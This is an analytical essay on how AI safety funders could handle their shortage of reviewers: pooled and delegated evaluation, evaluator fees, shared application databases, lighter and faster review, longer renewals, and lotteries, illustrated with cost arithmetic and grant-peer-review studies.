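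When two funders merge their money and keep both sets of reviewers, they have more time for each applicant. The main weakness of pooling as a remedy for the shortage of reviewers is that a second funder may bring only money. The pool then has more dollars per reviewer hour, which makes small grants harder to justify. Moskovitz brought money but no extra evaluators to the 2026 round, which may be part of why grants grew, though Zvi also thought the opportunities were much better than in earlier years.

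Lightcone Commons tries to fix the problem by letting evaluators specialize. They don't have to read every application or attend meetings. Habryka suggests they spend 40 to 50 hours getting started and then 20 to 30 hours per round. A screening team first reads every application, adds ratings and subject tags, and checks for AI-written text. Evaluators also get AI tools and a budget for using them.

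Specializing saves time, but an unusual project may fall outside everyone's specialty. Zvi plans to leave out applications beyond his core interests by default. If the other evaluators do the same, the screening team's ratings may decide whether anyone looks at such a project. One commenter asked Habryka whether the staff's personal criteria would direct a significant amount of money. The platform could check this by giving evaluators a random sample of low-rated applications without showing the ratings.

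### What a 2% fee rewards

Evaluators at Lightcone Commons receive 2% of the money they direct, so an evaluator with $1 million to direct earns $20,000 whether it goes to one grant or to 40 grants of $25,000. If each small grant takes ten hours to review, the evaluator earns $500 per grant, or $50 an hour, and less after counting the time spent on rejected applications. If the $1 million grant takes 40 hours, the evaluator earns $500 an hour.

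So the fee may give evaluators the same reason as busy funders to prefer large grants. This is an inference from how the fee works, not from the grants that evaluators have recommended. Two things probably weaken the effect. Funders choose which evaluators to follow, and they have little reason to pay for advice from one who recommends only large, famous organizations. Evaluators also have reputations to protect, and Habryka says that many of the most effective grants are small.

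Still, the platform could easily avoid the problem by paying evaluators by the hour, or a fixed amount for each small application they investigate. Two percent of a $20 million round is $400,000, which would pay for 4,000 hours at $100 an hour, so the total cost would be no higher. But evaluators would then be paid the same whether or not any funder found their advice useful, so combining this with the platform's current payment method seems sensible.

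### Sharing applications but not decisions

Funders can also share information about applicants while making their own decisions. Matt Brooks and colleagues are building grantmaking.ai for this purpose. *We're building grantmaking.ai* describes the site as a public database with a profile for every organization, project and independent researcher looking for AI safety funding. It is mainly intended for donors with $100,000 to $10 million or more who don't know the field's insiders. Applicants can add how long their money will last and where else they have applied, and experienced reviewers can publish their favorite projects and explain their choices.

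An up-to-date profile could quickly show other funders whether an organization is still waiting for a decision from Coefficient or has been turned down, the uncertainty that worried Larks. It would save less time on judging the plan and the people, which donors still have to do themselves or leave to a reviewer they trust. The site might eventually increase the number of such reviewers, because people can use it to build a public record of their judgments before anyone hires them.

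The commenter Chris Leong asked how much Brooks had thought about the harm a site like this could do to the whole field. Brooks said that anyone who wanted to stay out of the database could do so, and listed several risks:

- Bad reviews could lead donors to fund harmful projects.
- Public criticism could hurt people and their work.
- Applicants could start competing for popularity.

Brooks thought all of these were manageable, but hadn't yet decided how to handle negative comments. Publishing them will put off some good applicants, but a site with only praise will make weak projects harder to spot.

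Lightcone Commons shares applications more privately. It has brought in recent ones from the Long-Term Future Fund, Manifund and grantmaking.ai, so some applicants entered its first round without filling out another form. According to Lightcone Commons' *Apply via the Epistemics Fund*, applications to that specialized fund, which the nonprofit Ought sponsors, also enter the standard round. Funders, evaluators and people with budgets for immediate grants can all see applications by default, according to Lightcone Commons' *Apply for funding*. This is much better than a public page for applicants with sensitive work, but many more people will read their applications than if they had written to one funder.

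### When the shared review is wrong

A shared review also makes mistakes more damaging. Suppose a good but strange project has an even chance of persuading any one funder. If five funders review it independently, there is a 97% chance that at least one says yes, but if all five rely on a single review, the chance is 50%. Zvi also faults cautious regranting organizations for making correlated mistakes.

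The S-process avoids the worst of this because each evaluator makes a separate ranking instead of joining in a single verdict, and nobody at Lightcone Commons can veto a grant that another funder wants to make. One enthusiastic evaluator with enough money to direct can therefore get a strange project funded.

The same freedom makes it easier to fund something harmful. If each of ten evaluators independently has a 5% chance of mistaking a harmful project for a good one, there is about a 40% chance that at least one will recommend it. Habryka responds that people with very different views can criticize each other's plans on the platform and still cooperate where they agree. The platform may also refuse to handle a particular grant through its own nonprofit or company, but the funder can still pay the recipient directly.

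The evaluators aren't fully independent. Habryka selects all of them except those funders bring, and they can see each other's rankings by default. The Survival and Flourishing Fund named Zvi and Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, among its evaluators for 2025, and both signed up for the first round of Lightcone Commons. An applicant turned down by one may face some of the same evaluators at the other. Adding evaluators from outside this group would do more to prevent shared mistakes than running more rounds with the same people.

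The donors' wealth may also be correlated. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, suspects that both Tallinn and Moskovitz have a lot of their wealth tied to AI. If the value of AI companies collapsed, the two biggest named donors in Lightcone Commons' first round could have to cut back at the same time, along with the AI company employees whom the platform hopes to attract. A commenter on Chen's questions suggested that this might not matter much, because funding would be worth much less in such a world. That could be true if a crash meant that powerful AI was much further away, but a group that had just hired staff could still struggle to pay them.

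Conflicts of interest are hard to avoid in a small field, and several of the first evaluators have more than one role. Habryka runs the platform, which takes a 3% fee. Caleb Parikh leads the Long-Term Future Fund and the AI Risk Mitigation Fund, which both put money into the round. Yafah Edelman is chief strategy officer at Epoch AI, which depends partly on grants. These jobs also give them the knowledge of the field that they need as evaluators.

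In the discussion of FTX's regrantors, Young called for stronger reporting of conflicts and suggested prediction markets on whether Lightcone Commons' evaluators would fail to declare an important conflict. Young also wanted someone to investigate Coefficient, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Lightcone Commons, and invited investigative journalists to apply to Lightcone Commons for funding to do it, although a journalist who took the money would also have a conflict of interest. Austin Chen proposed an "AI safety court" that would hear complaints and publish its reasoning. A court might settle serious disputes, but it would be slow for ordinary conflicts such as friendships and shared employers. Evaluators could list those next to each recommendation in a few minutes, so that funders could decide how much weight to give the advice.

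## Whether funders could review less

Delegating or sharing a review makes sense only if the grant needs a careful review. Several commenters on the hiring post that Muehlhauser published as lukeprog doubted that grants need one, or that grantmakers' time was in short supply.

### The dispute over what is scarce

Scott Alexander based his challenge on the Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose temporary reviewers direct millions of dollars after a month or two of work. He argued that if this works, grantmaking must be fairly easy, and Coefficient should be able to do the same. If grantmaking is harder than it looks, he argued, the fund is doing harm and should stop. He couldn't see how the fund could be doing good while Coefficient begged for grantmakers and strong organizations stayed short of money.

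Muehlhauser gave four reasons for these funding gaps, and only two involve reviewer time. Coefficient can't recheck recent grantees every few months, and others are waiting in its queue. The other two reasons are that a grantee may want more varied funders and that its extra spending may fall short of Coefficient's bar. Those would remain however many grantmakers Coefficient hired, so a funding gap at a well-known organization is weak evidence of a shortage of grantmakers. Another commenter, Julia Wise, pointed out that Coefficient had already funded almost all of the five organizations Alexander named, most of them within the past year.

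Quick review may also work well for only some applicants. Muehlhauser noted that many of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's latest grantees had earlier grants from Coefficient. Muehlhauser also knew of specific information that counted against some other grantees, and wondered whether reviewers with more time would have made the same decision. The fund's short reviews may therefore rely partly on Coefficient's long ones, in which case they would be less reliable for applicants whom nobody has investigated.

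Marcus Abramovitch challenged the claim of a shortage more directly, estimating that there are 28 AI safety workers per grantmaker. When cb, a grantmaker at Coefficient, objected to the ratio, Abramovitch replied that it must matter, since everyone would agree that some grantmakers should do other work if there were one for every worker. That is true, but 28 to one is far from one to one. The commenter David T thought AI safety had fewer grantmakers per specialist than fields such as space technology, though those fields may need more because their applications can run to 75 pages.

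Abramovitch also suggested that if money is more plentiful than good projects, grantmakers should perhaps leave to work on projects themselves. This is a reasonable argument against hiring more grantmakers, but small applicants would then have even fewer people to read their proposals. Even if Coefficient is short of review time only because its staff spend so much time finding founders, small proposals still go unread.

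Aaron Scher raised a potentially more serious objection, which depends on whether a funder has plenty of money and plenty of strong applicants. If it has both, the existing grantmakers could lower their bar and fund more, though extra staff might help them avoid harmful projects. If it has plenty of money but few strong applicants, which Scher thought was closest to Coefficient's position, extra reviewers may have little to do. Jay K thought there might be plenty of both, depending partly on how much one values having many partial defenses against AI risks.

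If strong applicants are also rare among people asking for small grants, most unread proposals deserve rejection and the review-cost argument largely fails. The best evidence that they are not rare is the July round at grantmaking.ai, where reviewers endorsed 91 projects and had money for only 33. But those reviewers were choosing grants of about $30,000, and Coefficient might have rejected most of the 91, so Scher's objection remains open.

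In *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*, Caleb Parikh doubts that evaluator hours are the largest obstacle. His doubt limits the argument more than it refutes it. A hundred hours from someone who can't tell when a strange idea is good may help very little, so a funder can't fix the problem just by adding hours. But people who can tell also have limited time, as the Long-Term Future Fund found.

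Alexander's challenge remains the most serious. If large funders could pick small projects as well with a quick look as with a long investigation, review costs would no longer be a good reason to avoid small grants.

### Cutting every review or only the small ones

A commenter called Buhl asked Muehlhauser why Coefficient didn't investigate less instead of hiring more people. Hazell replied to Buhl that investigations were already less rigorous than a year earlier, but warned that this was a subjective impression. No funder seems to have published a comparison of grants made before and after the change.

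Lighter review doesn't automatically help small projects. Suppose the ten-person team in the earlier example cuts its reviews from 40 hours to 20. It can now make 200 grants a year instead of 100. If its budget stays at $100 million, the average grant falls to $500,000 and smaller projects get funded. If its budget doubles and it knows of enough large projects, it can make 200 grants of $1 million, and small projects are no better off.

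Coefficient in 2026 looks more like the second case, because its spending on AI was growing very fast. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's reviewers had nine minutes or less per application that year, and 64% of the money still went to previous grantees. A funder that wants to help small applicants has to shorten its reviews of small grants by more than its reviews of large ones.

Science funders often don't scale their review to the size of the grant. Pollitt, Taylor and colleagues (2026), in *The costs and benefits of research grant funding peer review*, surveyed applicants, reviewers and panel members in four British government funding schemes. The average request ranged from £677,000 in one scheme to £1.67 million in another, but the reviewers' time cost between £1,528 and £1,886 per application in all four. The scheme with the largest requests cost less in reviewers' time than the one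 with the smallest. This is some of the clearest evidence that review costs can stay nearly flat as grants grow, although only 11% of those surveyed responded and none of the schemes specialized in grants as small as $20,000.

The Austrian Science Fund (FWF) adjusts the number of reviewers to the size of the request. *Process and Impact Evaluation of FWF's 1000 Ideas program* (Vingre, Machado et al., 2026) explains that the fund's main program uses two reviewers for requests up to €450,000 and adds one for each further €200,000. A request for €1.05 million therefore gets five reviewers. But a request for €50,000 still gets two, so the rule doesn't reduce review for small grants.

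A stricter rule would cap the value of review time at a share of the grant, say 5%. At the earlier figure of $2,500 an hour for a large funder, a $1 million grant would justify 20 hours of review and a $50,000 grant would justify one. If the funder accepts one application in three, each application for a $50,000 grant gets 20 minutes. Under the same rule, an intermediary whose time is worth $100 an hour could spend about eight hours on each. Twenty minutes may be enough to approve another small grant to a familiar organization, but it is rarely enough to judge an applicant the funder doesn't know. A large funder should therefore usually send small requests from unfamiliar applicants elsewhere.

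### Shorter forms and faster answers

Pollitt and colleagues quote an official review of British research bureaucracy that urged funders to ask for little information at first and more as an applicant's chances improve. In their study, applicants bore 89% of the cost of the process, and reviewers and panels bore the rest. Shorter forms would therefore mostly save applicants' time, although reviewers would also have less to read.

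Applicants still put a lot of work into short forms. *Streamlined research funding using short proposals and accelerated peer review* (Barnett, Herbert and colleagues, 2015) studied an Australian health research center that asked for proposals of fewer than 1,200 words. Applicants spent an average of seven days on them, according to *What works for peer review and decision-making in research funding*. That was still much less than the weeks or months a full proposal can take. British researchers interviewed for *An in-depth exploration of researcher experiences of time and effort* complained that two-stage applications moved much of the work to the first stage, because they had to plan the research and get approvals early. Independent AI safety researchers have no university approvals to collect, so a short form might save them more time.

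Reviewers may not need full proposals. *Do Grant Proposal Texts Matter for Funding Decisions?* (Research on Research Institute, 2025) describes an experiment in a Dutch Research Council competition for early-career awards of €800,000. Half of the panelists, chosen at random, saw each applicant's CV and full proposal, while the others saw the CV and a one-paragraph summary. Simsek, de Vaan and van de Rijt found no detectable difference in how the two groups ranked the applicants.

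This suggests that a funder could drop much of the proposal without changing its decisions, but it doesn't show that the decisions were good. The panelists may have relied mainly on the CVs, which would favor people with impressive records. An unknown applicant with a good idea has more to lose than they do if the funder stops reading proposals.

The best-known example of fast review is Fast Grants, which economist Tyler Cowen, Stripe chief executive Patrick Collison and bioengineer Patrick Hsu ran during the COVID-19 pandemic. The application form took 30 minutes or less, and they promised decisions within 48 hours, according to Research Money's *A philanthropy-backed experiment in fast, flexible funding for COVID-19 delivered results*. Fortune (2023) reports that the first round of grants did go out in 48 hours. By the end of 2020 the program had raised over $50 million and made more than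 260 grants, according to RealKM (2021), for an average of roughly $190,000 per grant if it gave out all of the money.

Marginal Revolution's *What we learned doing Fast Grants* (2021) reports a survey of recipients in which 64% said the work wouldn't have happened without the grant, and another 32% said the grant sped up their work by a few months. Recipients have a reason to speak well of a grant, but even if half of the 64% were wrong, the program would have made a lot of research possible very quickly.

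Fast Grants could rely on vetting by applicants' institutions, which small AI safety funds usually can't do. It accepted only lead researchers who were already working on COVID-19, and their institutions had decided that they could run a project. BlueDot's courses similarly help it vet applicants. A fund that takes applications from anyone has to vet them itself or accept more mistakes.

### Longer renewals

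Funders can also review the same grantee less often. Suppose the ten-person team renews 60 grants every year at 17 hours each, or 1,020 hours in total. If it renewed them for three years at a time, it would need an average of 340 hours a year. The 680 hours saved each year would be enough to review five or six new grants at 120 hours each.

That is a modest gain, because renewals already took little effort to review. In return, the funder commits its money earlier and loses two chances to stop supporting a project that isn't working. A yearly call with the grantee could reduce this risk, provided it doesn't turn into a full review.

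Longer grants may help small grantees more. A researcher who gets a year's pay instead of six months' applies half as often and spends less time worrying about the next grant. It is less clear that the research would change. In *Money, Time, and Grant Design*, Myers and Tham (2023) asked a representative sample of academic researchers how hypothetical grants would affect their plans. Longer grants made tenured professors more willing to take risks, but not other researchers. An independent researcher has even less job security than an untenured academic and might still choose safe projects to help win the next grant. Longer and larger grants also made respondents less focused on speed, which could be good for careful work but less welcome to a funder that expects powerful AI soon.

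### Judging ideas and people separately

For most applications, a reviewer has to judge both an unfamiliar idea and an unfamiliar person. Kim (2026), in *What's wrong with grantmaking?*, proposes separating the two judgments. Specialists would work out what the field needs and write detailed project plans. Funders would publish the plans and take applications from people who want to carry them out, so a reviewer would only have to judge whether an applicant could do the job.

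Kim's main example is the Launch Sequence, a program at the think tank Institute for Progress. It accepts ideas from people who don't intend to lead the project. It pays $10,000 for a proposal it publishes and $1,000 for an idea, then helps find funding and a leader. In the discussion of the lukeprog post, Jay K counted some Launch Sequence projects among the successes of active grantmaking.

Suppose judging an idea takes 20 hours and judging a person takes another 20. A funder that accepts one in three ordinary applications spends 120 hours on review per grant. If three people instead apply to carry out the same plan, the funder spends 20 hours on the plan and 60 on the people, or 80 in total. The saving disappears if the funder's own staff spend more than 40 hours writing the plan, or if none of the applicants is good enough.

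Buhl was skeptical of handing ideas to other people. Based on some experience helping to start projects, Buhl thought that founding one project oneself was usually more effective than getting others to found two, because a vision is hard to pass on and most people with enough talent are already doing something equally good. Kim's approach also doesn't help someone whose best idea would not have occurred to any specialist. It would work best for projects that many people could run, such as an incident database, with an open call alongside it.

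The Austrian Science Fund's 1000 Ideas program gives grants of roughly €75,000 to €190,000 for unusual, high-risk research, and its reviewers judge a seven-page proposal without seeing the applicant's name or CV. Some people involved in the selection told Vingre and colleagues that anonymity made it harder to judge whether applicants could carry out the work. It also didn't always hide who they were. One reviewer in a small field tried to guess who wrote two proposals and got one right.

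Austria can take this risk partly because every applicant must have at least a half-time job at a research institution. An AI safety fund could first read proposals with the names removed, then vet the few applicants whose ideas it liked. That would give unknown applicants a fairer first reading without funding anyone the fund hadn't vetted.

### Drawing lots

VeryJerry, a reader of Muehlhauser's post, suggested setting a bar and choosing at random among the applicants above it, rather than letting millions of dollars sit in the bank. Several science funders do this, including the British Academy and the Volkswagen Foundation, according to *A Principled Approach to Randomized Selection under Uncertainty* (2025). The paper also raises the objection that a lottery can fund a clearly weaker proposal over a stronger one.

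The British Academy has used a lottery since 2022 for research grants of up to £10,000. Its fellows first check whether each application is good enough, and about 60% pass. The academy's *Partial randomisation trial extended after diversity of applicants and award holders increases* (2025) reports that applications per round rose from about 600 to over 1,100. The share of awards going to researchers of Asian or Asian British heritage rose from 11% to 17%. In the 2025–26 round, the academy made 244 awards from over 1,200 applications.

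A funder that runs this kind of lottery still has to read every application. With 1,100 applications instead of 600, the British Academy's assessors save time only if checking an application against the threshold takes less than about 55% as long as a full assessment did. The head of the Leverhulme Trust, which helps pay for the grants, said the burden on reviewers had fallen, but neither organization said how many hours reviewing took.

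Austria's lottery saves even less time. In the 1000 Ideas program, two members of the science fund's board score each proposal. A jury then examines the best ones and meets to discuss them. The jury recommends some for immediate funding, and the board draws a similar number at random from the others that the jury found worthy. The process takes about five months. By the end of 2025, the program had funded 107 of 1,135 applications.

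The lottery seems to change which projects win. In *Funding high-risk research*, Vingre reports that applicants' past citations mattered less and signs of novelty mattered more than in the fund's ordinary program. That could help newcomers with unusual ideas. But about half of the unfunded applicants who answered the survey associated the lottery with a greater risk of choosing poor projects, although 57% accepted it for this program.

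A lottery after review divides scarce money among projects that reviewers consider good. A funder with plenty of money but too few reviewers needs to limit reviews, so it should draw lots before reading full proposals.

A German foundation for university teaching has used a lottery to limit how many full proposals it reviews. Luebber, Krach and colleagues (2025), in *Lottery before peer review is associated with increased female representation*, studied the foundation's 2024 round, which offered €50 million in grants of up to €400,000. The foundation received 6,033 short expressions of interest, removed the ineligible ones and drew 500 at random. It let those 500 applicants submit full proposals. 461 did, and 152 of them got funding.

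Reviewers reported spending an average of 1.89 hours on each full proposal. With three reviewers per proposal, reviewing took about 2,600 hours in total, or 17 per grant. If all 5,792 eligible applicants had sent full proposals, it would have taken almost 33,000 hours. Luebber and colleagues estimated that the whole process cost 8.4% of the budget, compared with 26.3% under ordinary review. Most of the saving was in applicants' time. Even so, the 1,500-character expression of interest took applicants about six hours on average, plus nearly five from their collaborators.

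They couldn't assess the quality of the proposals, and grants for teaching may differ from grants for research. The bigger problem for AI safety is that the draw ignores merit. Only about one in 12 eligible applicants got through. If ten applicants had outstanding projects, the draw would have about a 40% chance of excluding all of them. A funder that expects a few projects to do most of the good would lose a lot this way.

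But a lottery before review may be better than closing a call. If Coefficient had kept its AI governance call open but reviewed only 60 randomly drawn applications a year, at 20 hours each, the reviews would have taken 1,200 hours a year, as much reviewing time as one grantmaker had in the earlier example. Coefficient could also have removed the plainly hopeless applications first and given the most promising ones a better chance in the draw.

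In theory, lotteries save applicants effort too. *Contest models highlight inherent inefficiencies of scientific funding competitions* (2018) argues that people in an ordinary competition have to keep improving their proposals to beat each other, while in a lottery they only need to qualify. The evidence is mixed. In a survey of applicants to a lottery at New Zealand's Health Research Council, 75% said the draw hadn't changed how long they spent on their applications.

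A lottery also gives funders an unusually good way to measure what their grants achieve, because winners and losers differ only by chance. In *The impact of winning funding on researcher productivity*, Barnett, Blakely and colleagues compared winners and losers of New Zealand's funding lotteries, following 88 researchers for an average of 3.8 years. A study that small can detect only large effects, but an AI safety fund that made hundreds of small grants by lottery could detect smaller ones.

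### What lighter review lets through

A funder that checks less depends more on what applicants write about themselves. *Grant applications and grand narratives* warns that people who feel no need to be truthful are very good at telling grantmakers what they want to hear, while good applicants who lack confidence do badly. Asking for finished work helps with both problems, because code or a published test is harder to fake than a plan and doesn't require self-promotion.

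More checking is worthwhile only up to a point. Suppose a fund makes 100 grants of $20,000 and five of them go to frauds, for a loss of $100,000. Two more hours of checks on each grant would cost $20,000 in total at an intermediary whose time is worth $100 an hour, so catching one fraud would cover the cost. At $2,500 an hour, the same checks would cost $500,000, five times the most they could save.

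Harmful projects are a stronger reason for careful review, because a small grant can do a lot of damage. A $10,000 project that published an easy way to remove a model's safety training could do more harm than a badly run $2 million fellowship. Astral Codex Ten reports that reviewers in Alexander's first grants round worried that terrorists, dictators or researchers making AI more powerful might use some of the work if it succeeded. The cost of checking for this kind of harm is fixed in the strict sense, because it depends on the project's subject and not on its budget.

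Checking for danger doesn't have to take long for most projects. If a reviewer spent 15 minutes on each application and another ten hours on the one in ten that raised concerns, the average would be about an hour and a quarter. A fund that uses a lottery should finish these checks before it promises anyone money.

A funder that makes hundreds of quick grants will make some that look foolish later, and critics may not care how small they were. The Austrian Science Fund tells applicants to its 1000 Ideas program that it expects some projects to fail. An AI safety funder could do the same, but a warning won't protect it if a grant causes harm.

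Making it easier to apply can also attract more applications, which use up the time that lighter review saves. Fast Grants expected a few hundred applications at most and received 4,000 serious ones within a week, according to RealKM, and it later gave its reviewers more time. If a fund halves the time it spends on each application but gets twice as many for the same number of grants, it saves no time. Applicants could make this worse by using language models to write applications, even if the models also help funders screen them. In Germany, expressions of interest rose from 4,918 in 2023 to 6,033 in 2024, but the foundation still invited about 500 full proposals because it had fixed the size of the draw in advance.
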